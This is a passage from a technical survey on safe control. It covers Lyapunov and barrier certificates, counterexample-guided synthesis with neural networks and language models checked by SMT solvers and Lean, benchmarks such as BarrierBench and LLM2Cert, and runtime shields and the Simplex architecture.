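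The result depends on what a discontinuous policy does at a jump. Ryan (2002) found that Brockett's obstruction persists for discontinuous policies if the model allows a suitable set of velocities at each state. Clarke and colleagues avoid this obstruction with a controller that measures the state, holds one input for a short interval, and then measures again. Malisoff, Krichman and Sontag (2004), in *Global Stabilization for Systems Evolving on Manifolds*, used the same sample-and-hold definition to extend the theorem to curved state spaces such as the circle, where the controller picks a direction at the point opposite its goal.

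The policy is explicit only once the control Lyapunov function is known. A theorem establishes that this function exists by defining its value at each state in terms of the optimal way to steer the plant from there to the resting point. Computing the function from this definition requires solving an optimal control problem for every state.

### Certificates that exist but are hard to find

A theorem that every stable system has a certificate is called a converse theorem. Its proof typically builds the certificate from the solutions of the equations of motion. For systems that settle quickly enough, for example, V(x) can be the integral of the squared distance from the resting point along the future path from x. This is little help to an engineer who wants a certificate precisely because the paths have no known formula.

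In practice, a program searches for a Lyapunov function V within a limited family, often polynomials. It can require V and its rate of decrease to be sums of squares, which makes them non-negative. It can then find the coefficients by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimization. A failed search does not show that the system is unstable, because a valid V may lie outside the family.

Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo (2011), in *A globally asymptotically stable polynomial vector field with no polynomial Lyapunov function*, gave a simple example:

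x′ = −x + xy, y′ = −y.

The function log(1 + x²) + y² proves that the system ẋ = −x + xy, ẏ = −y is stable, but no polynomial does. A path can travel extremely far from the origin before it returns. From x = 10 and y = 20, the system reaches y = 2 after 2.3 seconds, but by then x is about 66 million. In general, a path that starts at x = k and y = 2k reaches x = e^(2(k − 1)) when y = 2. A polynomial Lyapunov function would have to decrease along this path, but its value grows exponentially with k at the second point and only as a power of k at the start. Ahmadi and El Khadir (2018), in *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields*, used this argument to rule out ratios of polynomials as well.

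The example matters less if the plant stays in a bounded region. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (Ahmadi and Parrilo, 2013) cites Matthew Peet's theorem that polynomial Lyapunov functions exist on bounded regions when the system settles exponentially fast. The system above does so near its resting point. Homogeneous systems, in which every term has the same degree, never settle exponentially fast if that degree is 3 or more, so the theorem does not cover them. Ahmadi had conjectured that every stable homogeneous polynomial system still has a polynomial Lyapunov function.

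Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field With No Polynomial Lyapunov Function*, disproved the conjecture with a system of degree 3 in two variables. In terms of the distance r from the resting point and the angle θ, it is

r′ = r³(−1 + 5 cos 2θ), θ′ = r².

The system circles the resting point, moving outwards in some directions and inwards in others, but inwards on average. The function r²e^(−5 sin 2θ) decreases throughout the motion because the exponential compensates for the outward stretches. To do this, the exponential has to vary by a factor of about 22,000 around a circle.

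No polynomial varies in the right way. Let P be a positive homogeneous polynomial of degree 2N, and let p(θ) be its values on the unit circle. Liu and Fitzsimmons considered g = p′/(2Np), the relative slope of P per unit of degree, and measured how strongly it oscillates twice per turn by its second Fourier coefficient. For every such polynomial, this coefficient is less than 1 in size. If P never increased along the motion, the coefficient would have to be at least 3/2. Raising the degree does not help, because both bounds are independent of it. The same system does have an explicit Lyapunov function that is a ratio of polynomials:

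(x² + y²) · ((x² − xy + y²) / (x² + xy + y²))⁵.

Liu and Fitzsimmons found the counterexample with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, checked the arguments themselves, and published a machine-checked proof. The example shows that a search restricted to polynomials can reject a good policy. If this system were a closed loop, the search would fail at every polynomial degree.

Ahmadi and El Khadir proved that every stable homogeneous polynomial system has a Lyapunov function that is a ratio of polynomials, with a power of the squared distance from the resting point as its denominator. A program that tries one degree after another will eventually find such a function by semidefinite programming. They also proved that the required degree cannot be bounded using only the number of variables and the degree of the system, but left open whether a bound could be computed from the system's coefficients.

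Shevchenko, Liu and Liu (2026) proved, in *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, that for every odd degree from 3 upwards and every sufficiently large number of variables, no algorithm can decide whether a homogeneous polynomial system is stable. This rules out a computable limit on the search, because a program could search up to that limit and declare the system unstable if it found nothing. The search ends for every stable system, but no program can calculate in advance, for all of these systems, how long to search before giving up.

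## Choosing the policy first and proving it safe afterwards

Every method described so far derives the policy from something else, such as a solved game, a proof or a certificate. Engineers can also choose the policy first and then try to prove that the closed loop is safe. The policy might be a trained neural network, a hand-written formula or a language model's suggestion, all of which a machine can already run. The safety proof can be non-constructive, because nobody needs to extract a policy from it.

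### Some action or this action

A proof about a safe set can establish either of two claims:

- In every state of the set, some permitted action keeps the system in the set.
- In every state of the set, the action that the policy chooses keeps the system in the set.

The second claim implies the first, because the policy is an example of the controller that the first says exists, but not vice versa. For the vehicle in front of the wall, in continuous time and with brakes of strength 1, the barrier function B = d − v²/2 satisfies the first claim because full braking stops B from falling. A policy that always brakes at half strength does not satisfy the second, because B then falls at rate v/2. Yet this policy is safe if the vehicle starts far enough from the wall. Its stopping distance is v², so d − v² is a certificate for it. At speed 2, this certificate requires 4 metres instead of 2. A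 check can therefore fail because of the certificate rather than the policy.

Vertovec and colleagues verify that a safe input exists. In the plants they consider, each input has a linear effect, so its best value is always one of its two limits. The verifier can therefore take the larger of the values at those limits instead of searching for an input, but the running controller still has to choose one, usually by solving a quadratic program. Cao and colleagues use LLM2Cert to verify that a particular policy is safe, so the policy runs without further computation. The proof covers only that policy, so any later change, such as more training, requires a new proof.

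### Proposal, counterexample and repair

Most methods of this kind use counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, a technique from program synthesis. A learner proposes a policy and a certificate that satisfy the conditions at a finite number of sample states. A verifier then searches the whole region for a state that violates a condition. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to the samples and tries again. If the verifier proves that no such state exists, the proposal is correct.

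For example, let x′ = x³ + u for x between −2 and 2, with the policy u = −kx and the Lyapunov function V = x². V changes at the rate 2x²(x² − k), so it falls wherever x² is below k. A learner with samples at 0.5 and 1 might choose k = 2. The verifier finds the counterexample x = 1.8, and the learner raises k to 3.5. The verifier then finds x = 2, and the learner raises k to 5. Since x² is never above 4, no counterexample remains.

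Only the verifier has to be reliable, so the learner can be a training algorithm, a random search or a language model. In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, Abate (2025) calls it unintuitive to pair an imprecise learner with a formal verifier, but finds that this works surprisingly well on many kinds of problems.

*Neural Lyapunov Control*, by Chang, Roohi and Gao, brought this loop to neural networks in 2019. Their learner trained a network as the Lyapunov function while adjusting the policy, and the SMT solver dReal searched for counterexamples. SMT solvers work with the network's exact formula, which becomes slow as networks grow. Later methods replace that formula with simpler bounds.

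### Bounding a network over a region

A common type of neuron computes a weighted sum y of its inputs and outputs relu(y), which is y if y is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose y ranges from a negative number l to a positive number h. Then relu(y) is at least 0 and at most h(y − l)/(h − l), the straight line that joins its values at the two ends. Linear bound propagation replaces each neuron with such a pair of lines and combines them layer by layer into two linear functions of the state, which bound the network's output from below and above everywhere in the region.

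Suppose a small policy network computes the input

u = relu(x) − relu(x − 1)

for x between −2 and 2, and the input must stay below 1.5. The true maximum is 1, but the verifier has to establish this from the bounds. For the whole range, the first neuron is at most 0.5x + 1 and the second at least 0, so the bound on u is 0.5x + 1, which reaches 2. This is too loose, so the verifier splits the range in half and repeats the computation on each part.

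| Range of x | Upper bound on u | Its largest value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to 2 | 0.5x + 1 | 2 | split |
| −2 to 0 | 0 | 0 | proved |
| 0 to 2 | x | 2 | split |
| 0 to 1 | x | 1 | proved |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 1 | proved |

Splitting helps because a neuron whose sum does not change sign within a region is exactly linear there, so its bounds have no error.

A neural barrier function needs more than bounds on its output, because the safety condition involves its slope multiplied by the plant's velocity. Vertovec and colleagues extended the method to slopes. To bound a product pq when p is at least p₀ and q is at least q₀, they use the fact that (p − p₀)(q − q₀) cannot be negative. Hence

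pq ≥ p₀q + q₀p − p₀q₀,

and the right-hand side is linear. They also replace the equations of motion by linear approximations and add the largest possible error. Together, these bounds give one linear inequality for each region that implies the original condition.

With two state variables, the regions are triangles. If the inequality holds throughout a triangle, the verifier does not check it further. If the opposite bounds prove a violation, the network is not a valid barrier function. Otherwise, the verifier splits the triangle at its longest edge and checks both parts.

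Vertovec and colleagues verified networks for six systems with two to four state variables. The largest network had three hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons. Verification took between 1.7 seconds and 36 minutes on an old consumer graphics card. On four of the six systems, they compared their verifier with dReal, which took 11 and 30 minutes on two networks and ran out of time on the others. In the slowest of their own runs, the verifier examined about 3 million regions. The growing number of regions limits the method, since halving a region in each of n directions produces 2ⁿ pieces.

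### Random disturbances

Some disturbances, such as gusts of wind, can be arbitrarily strong, but very strong ones are rare. There may be no policy that is safe against every gust, but an engineer can still prove that a crash is unlikely. Abate describes certificates for this purpose called supermartingales. A safety certificate of this kind is a function V of the state that is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. Its expected value after each step must be at most its current value. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the value of V in the starting state.

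Suppose that under some policy a drone moves one metre away from a wall with probability 2/3 at each step, and one metre towards it with probability 1/3. Let V = (1/2)ᵈ, where d is the distance from the wall in metres. The expected next value is

(2/3)(1/2)ᵈ⁺¹ + (1/3)(1/2)ᵈ⁻¹ = (1/2)ᵈ,

so V stays the same on average. It equals 1 at the wall. From 10 metres away, the probability of ever hitting the wall is therefore at most 1/1024.

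The loop of proposal and repair also works when disturbances are random, except that the verifier checks an average over the disturbances instead of the worst case. Abate cites a method by Žikelić and colleagues that learns policies for reaching a goal while avoiding unsafe states in this setting.

### Approximate and strict verification

Many published proofs establish slightly less than the property they are named after. When dReal searches for a counterexample, it returns "unsat" if none exists. It can also return "δ-sat", which means that a counterexample exists if each condition is relaxed by a small amount δ. In that case, a counterexample to the original conditions may or may not exist.

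Proofs of stability run into this problem at the resting point. There V and its rate of change are both zero, so points very close to it violate the conditions within any tolerance. Researchers therefore often exclude a small neighbourhood of the resting point from the check. For example, let

x′ = 0.00005x − x³ and V = x².

V falls wherever |x| is above about 0.0071, so a check for |x| between 0.01 and 1 succeeds. But the resting point at 0 is unstable, and the system settles about 0.0071 to one side of it. This is close enough for many machines, but then the stated result should be only that the system comes close to 0.

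Other shortcuts change the system or the standard of proof. Some verifiers replace a sine with a few terms of its Taylor series. Vertovec and colleagues account for the resulting error. If the error is left out of the proof, the proof applies to a different system. Abate also cites work that omits the SMT solver and derives a statistical guarantee from the training samples.

### Language models as the learner

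*BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) tests language models as the learner. Its benchmark has 100 systems with one to eight state variables, and 68 of the systems need a policy as well as a barrier function. One agent retrieves a similar problem that the framework has already solved. A second proposes a barrier function and, where necessary, a policy. A third tests the proposal on 5,000 sample states and then passes it to an SMT solver. If the proposal fails, the second agent first adjusts the function's coefficients and later changes its form.

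With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, the framework solved 90 systems, compared with 41 for a single prompt. With OpenAI's older GPT-4o, it solved 46, compared with 17 for a single prompt. Claude's first attempts, which had the retrieved example but no feedback, solved 49 systems, only 8 more than the single prompt. Most of the improvement therefore came from feedback and further attempts.

Many of the systems are easy. In one published example, each step brings the state a hundred times closer to the resting point. In another, the policy has a separate, unlimited input for each of the four state variables, so it can push each one towards zero. When Cao and colleagues built their own benchmark, they kept only 32 of the 100 systems. They excluded 54 because the policy could cancel the difficult terms or because the extra variables made no real difference.

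Their framework, LLM2Cert, appeared in October 2026. It adds a second verifier, a proof checker called Lean. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposes a certificate and, if the plant has inputs, a policy. LLM2Cert turns the proposal into a list of inequalities, called obligations, and tests them on sample states. It then sends each obligation either to SMT solvers or to Lean. The same language model writes the proofs for Lean, and it cannot change the certificate or the obligations while doing so. If the proof fails, the model can make a new proposal, with a limit of five proposals in total within 40 minutes.

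Cao and colleagues illustrate the process with the plant

x₁′ = x₂ + u₀, x₂′ = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₁.

It starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). Each input must stay between −1 and 1. The language model proposed

B = 1 − x₁² − x₂², u₀ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²), u₁ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²).

This leads to four obligations:

- The policy respects the input limits. It does, because x/(1 + x²) is never larger than 1/2 in size.
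- B is at least 0 at every starting state. Its smallest value there is 0.64.
- B is negative throughout the unsafe disc. The nearest point of the disc is about 1.83 from the origin, so B is below −2.3.
- B increases whenever it equals 0, so the plant turns back at the edge of the unit disc.

SMT solvers proved the first three. The last contains a cosine, which two of the four solvers do not support. dReal supports it but needs limits on the variables, and cvc5 ran out of time after 30 seconds. LLM2Cert therefore passed the obligation to Lean. On the edge of the unit disc, B changes at the rate

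2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (0.2x₁² − 1.4)x₁x₂ + 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂².

Since x₁² and x₂² add up to 1, neither exceeds 1. The first two terms are therefore at least x₁² and x₂², so their sum is at least 1. The product x₁x₂ is at most 1/2 in absolute value, so the third term is at least −0.7. The last term is never negative, so the rate is at least 0.3. The language model's first two attempts at this proof failed because of a wrong lemma name and a misapplied lemma, and Lean accepted the third.

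This proof depends on the policy. Without any input, B would fall at a rate of about 0.3 where x₁ and x₂ are both 0.71, and the plant would leave the disc. Lean may not have been necessary. Both variables lie between −1 and 1 on the edge of the disc, and adding these limits to the obligation would have made it possible to run dReal on it. The margin of 0.3 is far larger than the tolerance of 0.001 that Cao and colleagues used.

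### How much LLM2Cert verified

The benchmark contains 105 systems. Cao and colleagues took 80 from the literature, extended 11 existing systems and constructed 14 new ones.

| Configuration | Literature (80) | Extended (11) | New (14) | All (105) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One proposal, no feedback | 54 | 4 | 5 | 63 |
| SMT solvers only | 53 | 3 | 1 | 57 |
| Lean only | 57 | 2 | 1 | 60 |
| Full LLM2Cert | 66 | 7 | 8 | 81 |

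Cao and colleagues got the figures for single proposals by counting the successes that had needed no feedback, rather than doing a separate run. The full framework's 18 further successes include some in which the model only repaired a Lean proof, so not all of the gain comes from better certificates and policies.

To compare the verifiers, Cao and colleagues gave each one the 81 certificates from the full run, with 15 minutes per obligation. SMT solvers verified all 41 certificates for polynomial systems but only 18 of the 40 others. Lean verified 30 of the polynomial certificates and 34 of the others. SMT solvers took 4 seconds on average for each certificate they verified, whereas Lean took almost 10 minutes. More time barely helped the SMT solvers, which verified 58 certificates with 30 seconds per obligation and 59 with 15 minutes.

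In the full run, SMT solvers proved 253 of the 296 obligations and Lean proved 43. The language model often chose which verifier to use, and it may have sent too many obligations to Lean. From their records, Cao and colleagues calculated that always trying SMT solvers first would have left only 26 obligations for Lean and still verified 80 of the 81 certificates. Most of those 26 concern how the certificate changes as the plant moves. The guarantee also varies in strength, because LLM2Cert accepts an SMT solver's answer of "unsat" without a proof that Lean could check.

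The model repaired far more proofs when it saw Lean's error messages. Of 26 obligations whose first proof had failed, it repaired one when told only that the proof had failed, 17 when given Lean's unprocessed messages, and 21 when given messages that classified the error and suggested existing lemmas.

Cao and colleagues also ran five earlier methods, including that of Vertovec and colleagues, on the systems each could accept, which covered 51 of the 105 systems in total. Together, the five methods certified 19 of these by their own criteria, and 11 of the certificates held under strict conditions. Of the other eight, four had only a δ-sat answer, which does not show that the certificate is wrong, and four from a method based on sums of squares failed the strict recheck. All four certificates from the method of Vertovec and colleagues passed. LLM2Cert verified 40 of the 51 systems under strict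 conditions, but missed two that an earlier method had certified by its own criteria.

This comparison comes from LLM2Cert's developers, and most of the systems come from published papers that may have been in the language model's training data. LLM2Cert solved 83% of the systems from the literature and 57% of the new ones. The new systems are harder, with five to ten state variables, so the gap could be due to memorization, difficulty or both.

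### What a failed search leaves open

Failing to find a verified policy does not show that no safe policy exists. If inputs to the earlier plant x′ = x³ + u are limited to between −1 and 1, no permitted input can stop x from growing at x = 1.5, where x³ is about 3.4. Unlike the algorithm for finite games, the loop of proposal and repair cannot establish this. It would continue until its time ran out, as it might on a difficult but solvable problem.

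LLM2Cert left 24 systems unresolved, but a failed run can be weak evidence about the system itself. Ten runs ended when a call to the language model for a Lean proof timed out or the overall deadline passed. Six never produced a proposal that the program could read, and one reached the usage limit of the language-model service. In three runs LLM2Cert confirmed a violation, but this refutes only the proposal.

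This matters less to an engineer who has already found the one safe policy they need. An engineer who is still searching can use the counterexamples to see where the proposals fail. A separate computation can sometimes show that no policy is safe from certain states, as CESAR does when it finds states from which the environment can force a crash. A converse theorem would guarantee that a certificate exists whenever the property holds. For probabilistic programs, Abate describes such theorems as a newer and less explored area, and notes that researchers have proved one for some supermartingale certificates.

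A successful proof can also cover far fewer states than a better policy could keep safe. The half-strength braking policy, for example, needs twice the stopping distance of full braking. LLM2Cert does not try to enlarge the set it certifies. In the example above, it proves safety for the unit disc, which is enough for starting states within 0.6 of the origin, but it proves nothing about the rest of the plane.

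### Small systems with known equations

The benchmarks are arguably far from real machines. Only 25 of the 105 systems have five or more state variables. Cao and colleagues found 29 such entries in the literature, but only 7 remained after they removed duplicates and systems that were simpler than they looked. Policies also play a small part in the results. Only 9 of the 296 obligations check that a policy respects its input limits, which suggests that most of the verified systems do not require a policy with limited inputs. Every proof assumes that the equations of motion are known exactly, and proofs for network policies usually ignore rounding in the deployed network.

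Dividing a large system into parts is one reply to the problem of size. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, study systems such as a line of vehicles, where a small disturbance at the front should not grow as it travels back. Each vehicle i has its own Lyapunov function Vᵢ, which must satisfy

Vᵢ(next state) ≤ the sum of γᵢⱼVⱼ(current state) + ψ|dᵢ|.

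The sum runs over vehicle i and its neighbours, and dᵢ is the disturbance acting on vehicle i. For each vehicle, the factors γᵢⱼ must add up to less than 1 by a fixed margin. Without disturbances, the largest of the Vᵢ then shrinks by at least a fixed percentage at each step, however many vehicles there are. The verifier can check each vehicle with only its neighbours instead of analysing the whole line at once.

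Zhou and colleagues also address unknown equations. They train a network to imitate the plant and verify the certificate on the network, but require Vᵢ to fall by an additional margin that covers the network's errors. To calculate the margin, they measure the largest error on a grid of states and add an allowance for how much larger the error could be between grid points. If the largest measured error is 0.01 and the allowance is 0.02, the network's prediction is never off by more than 0.03. If Vᵢ changes by at most 3 per unit of distance, a margin of 0.09 is enough.

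As printed, however, this condition cannot hold at the resting point. Every Vⱼ is zero there, so without disturbances the right-hand side minus the margin is −0.09, while Vᵢ is never negative. Such a proof has to exclude a neighbourhood of the resting point, so it can show only that the vehicles come close to it. The allowance between grid points also requires a limit on how sharply the real plant's response can change between states. Zhou and colleagues assume this limit is known from physics, because samples alone cannot establish it.

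## Keeping the extracted policy as a fallback for an unverified one

A neural network that is too large to verify may still drive better than any verified policy. Engineers can use both by letting the network drive while its actions keep the vehicle in the winning region, and switching to the verified policy when an action would take the vehicle out of it. The verified policy can be clumsy and wasteful, because it only has to keep the vehicle in the region. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this kind of enforcement as a practical complement to verification at design time, particularly for learned systems that nobody can verify completely.

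### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while the system was running. It combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor also returns control to the high-performance controller once the system is safe and stable again.

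Let S be a set of safe states that the system provably never leaves under the fallback. Before each step, the monitor checks whether the unverified policy's proposed action would keep the system in S for every possible disturbance. The action goes ahead if it passes, and the fallback acts if it fails or if no proposal arrives in time. Either way, the system stays in S and is therefore safe.

This argument uses no facts about the unverified controller, which could be a neural network, a language model or a random number generator. Developers can therefore retrain or replace it without a new proof. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) calls this property "separation" and warns that a widely used certification pattern violates the conditions for it. Developers can lose separation by measuring how often the monitor fails with one controller and assuming the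 same rate for the next, because the new controller may take the system into states the tests never covered.

### Why a shield needs every safe action

The program extracted from the proof about the vehicle in front of the wall always brakes, so it gives one safe action for each state. A monitor that knew only this action could not tell whether any other action was safe. It would have to replace them all, and a vehicle at rest would never move. To leave the other controller some freedom, the monitor needs the set of all safe actions, which it can read off the winning region. At d = 6 and v = 2, the choices are:

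| New speed | Distance left after the worst slip | Distance needed at the new speed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (brake) | 4 | 0 | allow |
| 2 (hold speed) | 3 | 2 | allow |
| 3 (accelerate) | 2 | 5 | block |

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) built shields of this kind for reinforcement learning, in which a program uses rewards to learn a policy by trial and error. Their algorithm combines a safety specification with a coarse finite model of the environment, solves the resulting safety game, and keeps every action that is certain to lead to a winning state. A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of these actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the learner choose first and replaces the choice only if it is unsafe. The post-posed shield also works with a policy that has finished learning, but it must stay in place after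 training because the learned policy may still propose unsafe actions.

One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank whose valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The game has 602 states. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since three seconds with the valve open can add 6 litres, enough to fill a tank holding 94. When the level gets too low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, since three seconds with the valve closed can drain 3.

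Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shields never block an action unnecessarily. If a shield blocks an action, then in some environment consistent with the model and the observations so far, that action could lead to a violation whatever the learner did next. Suppose each of the vehicle's moves has a 10% chance of a slip. After accelerating at d = 6 and v = 2, the hardest braking takes 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 metres without slips, exactly the distance available. Any slip in those three moves causes a crash, so the crash probability is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The shield has to block the acceleration even though the vehicle would usually stop in time.

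Alshiekh and colleagues compared learners with and without a shield. In one experiment, a simulated car had to drive around a block without touching the walls, and the shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. Shields also sped up learning for robots in two small grid worlds and for a controller for the water tank. In the video game Seaquest, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, without changing the learner's performance. The reported synthesis times were all about two seconds or less. These problems were small, and the grid-world experiments did not test what happens when the shield's model is wrong, because the model there was exact.

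If the environment does something that the model rules out, the construction counts the game as won for the shield, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. In the water-tank game, such events lead to a state from which the shield always wins, so it no longer needs to block any action.

### Checking the model while the system runs

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) had already introduced a way to check the model itself. The method starts from a proof that every run of the model is safe. The model alternates between a controller, which may choose any action from a permitted set, and motion under differential equations. The proof applies to a real system as long as the model could have produced each step of the system's behaviour. The check determines whether some run of the model leads from the values measured before a step to those measured after it.

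ModelPlex turns this question into an arithmetic formula without loops or differential equations, and proves that if the formula is true, the answer is yes. The running system only has to evaluate the formula on its measurements.

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, illustrate the result with a robot at distance d from an obstacle. The robot can choose any speed up to V, and at most ε seconds pass between decisions. The controller check for a proposed speed v⁺ is essentially

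(d ≥ εV and 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) or v⁺ = 0.

With V = 2 metres per second and ε = 0.5 seconds, the robot may drive only if it is at least 1 metre from the obstacle. A separate motion check tests whether the sensed movement is consistent with the maximum speed, so it fails if the distance shrinks by 1.5 metres in half a second. It does not compare the movement with the exact solution of the equations, because real sensor readings always deviate slightly from that solution. Bohrer and Platzer point out that engineers who find a ModelPlex check too restrictive can get a more permissive one by revising the proof to use weaker assumptions.

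VeriPhy puts the checks into a loop that reads the sensors, runs the unverified controller, substitutes the fallback if necessary, and checks the motion. A theorem prover verifies this loop. VeriPhy then replaces real numbers with intervals of machine numbers, so that the program can use the fallback when rounding leaves the result of the controller check uncertain. The verified compiler CakeML turns the program into machine code, and further proofs connect each stage to the next. Bohrer and colleagues ran the result on an ordinary commercial robot.

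The components that must still be trusted include the cores of two theorem provers (about 12,000 lines of code in total), a hand-written parser and the arithmetic solver. The unverified controller must also be unable to overwrite the memory of the program that checks it. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* reports that follow-up work based on constructive hybrid games made the execution more robust and covered more models.

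### After a failed check

If the controller check fails, the guarantee still holds in full, because the unsafe proposal never reaches the motors and the proved model allows the fallback's action.

If the motion check fails, the real system has already departed from the model, and the proof no longer applies. VeriPhy signals an error, and its safety theorem covers the run only up to that point. Mitsch and Platzer start a fallback action in this case too, but it is provably safe only if the real system's deviation from the model has a known limit. Without such a limit, the check can miss deviations between measurements, and the fallback is a best effort to reduce the danger as early as possible.

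For example, a slip of two metres instead of one can take the vehicle from d = 5 to d = 1 at speed 2. The motion check detects this, but braking then prevents a crash only if the vehicle doesn't slip on the next move. If the engineer had added a metre to every distance threshold, the same slip would have left the vehicle at least 2 metres from the wall, where braking is safe if road conditions return to normal.

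The check must also rest on a proof. Some shields use unverified barrier functions, and *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) points out that these carry no guarantee of correctness. Its method verifies the certificate while the system runs, over a limited time horizon.

### What shields cost in performance

A shield must allow for the worst case its model permits, so a vague model makes it restrictive. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lets the shield use measurements to become more permissive. Suppose a train can brake at 1 metre per second squared, but an unknown slope may reduce that by up to half. At 10 metres per second, the shield must reserve 100 metres for stopping. If measurements establish that the slope ahead reduces braking by at most a tenth, about 56 metres are enough.

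Measurements contain noise, so any such conclusion may be wrong. The engineer sets a total probability of error, and each conclusion uses up part of it. When none is left, the shield keeps its current bounds. The learner can decide when to draw conclusions but cannot see the measured values, because it could otherwise select only the favourable ones. The theorem guarantees safety with probability at least 1 minus the total probability of error.

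Feng and colleagues trained agents in simulation without a shield, with an adaptive shield, and with a fixed shield that ignored measurements. The table gives the average return (the total reward in an episode after training) and the average number of crashes without a shield.

| Task | Return, no shield | Return, adaptive shield | Return, fixed shield | Crashes in training, no shield | Crashes in testing, no shield |
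|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 110.7 | 1.3 |
| Train on irregular tracks, accurate sensors | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 102.7 | 0 |
| Train on regular tracks, noisy sensors | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94.3 | 0.7 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 325.7 | 0.7 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987.0 | 25.0 |

There were no crashes with either kind of shield, in training or in testing. The adaptive shield noticeably reduced the train's return on the hill, but the differences for the robot and the aircraft were within the variation between runs. Shielding increased training's computing time by at most 15%. The allowed probability of error was one in a thousand for the whole run on the hill and one in ten million per episode elsewhere, which adds up to one in a thousand over 10,000 episodes. The simulated worlds satisfied the shields'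 assumptions, so the absence of crashes is little evidence of how a shield with a wrong model would perform.

People also had to write the models and proofs. Of the 32 statements the case studies required, 27 needed little or no human help. Feng and colleagues estimate that an experienced user can prove each of the other five in under an hour.

Another way to reduce caution is to accept a small risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that computes the risk of every action in every state and blocks those above a threshold. For example, if the vehicle slips on one move in a thousand, accelerating at d = 6 and v = 2 leads to a crash with a probability of about 0.003. A threshold of 0.01 would allow this action, but 0.001 would block it. The tool's developers used these two thresholds for an agent that could slip into lava. Both shields let the agent earn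 high rewards early in training with few violations. Without a shield, it reached a reasonable reward but violated the safety requirement throughout training.

For continuous states, *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) presents a method that learns a set in which some policy can keep the system with high probability. The method enlarges the set using one part of the data and tests the enlarged set on another part. The shield uses the enlarged set only if it passes the test.

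When the controller cannot observe the whole state, a shield without probabilities can allow an action only if it is safe in every state that fits the observations. If the vehicle's sensor may read one metre too high, the true value could be 4 metres when the sensor reads 5, and 4 metres is too little to hold speed 2. Such shields take a lot of computation because there are so many possible states. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) divides the problem into smaller models that share information and solves them in parallel. In its experiments, this was more efficient and did not weaken the shields.

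### When the fallback stops the work

A cautious shield may make a task impossible. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, the robot had to cross a river by a bridge whose position it did not know. The fixed shield could never verify that a crossing was safe, so the robot never learned to cross. With the adaptive shield, it learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp, and follow the bank until it saw the bridge.

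In a Simplex system, the fallback's certified region determines how much freedom the other controller has. For example, a vehicle whose fallback brakes at half strength has to start braking at twice the distance. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by switching between several fallbacks for a mobile robot. An action is then acceptable if at least one of them can safely take over afterwards. In the paper's tests, the system stayed safe when faults were injected, and it shielded a controller that had learned by imitation. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes another approach, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller passes limited information to the complex one to reduce unnecessary interventions.

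Even a perfectly permissive safety shield does not make a system finish its task, since a vehicle that stands still is safe. Blocking bad actions cannot fully solve this, because the vehicle can still arrive after any single moment of waiting, even though it never arrives if it waits forever. A task with a deadline, such as "stop within two metres of the wall in at most 20 steps", is a safety property because a violation occurs at a definite step. If the designer adds a step counter to the state and the resulting game is winnable, the shield blocks waiting once any further delay could make the vehicle late.

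## Can the safe policy be computed at all, and at what cost?

A shield needs a program that can tell which actions keep the system in the winning region. In some games no such program exists, and no program can play a winning policy even though the controller can win. In other games a program can play a winning policy, but it needs more time or memory than any machine has.

### A three-move game that no program can win

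Rabin published such a game in 1957, and Suppes (1958) summarized it in a review. Two players choose whole numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), and each sees all earlier choices:

1. Player I picks i.
2. Player II picks j.
3. Player I picks k.

Player I wins if g(k) = i + j, where g is a fixed function that a program can compute. Otherwise player II wins. In control terms, player II is the controller and player I is the disturbance.

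Let S be the set of all values of g. Player II wins exactly when i + j lies outside S. If infinitely many numbers lie outside S, at least one of them is i or larger, so player II always has a winning reply.

Rabin chose g so that S is a simple set, a kind of set that Emil Post introduced in 1944. A set is simple if it meets three conditions:

- A program can list its elements.
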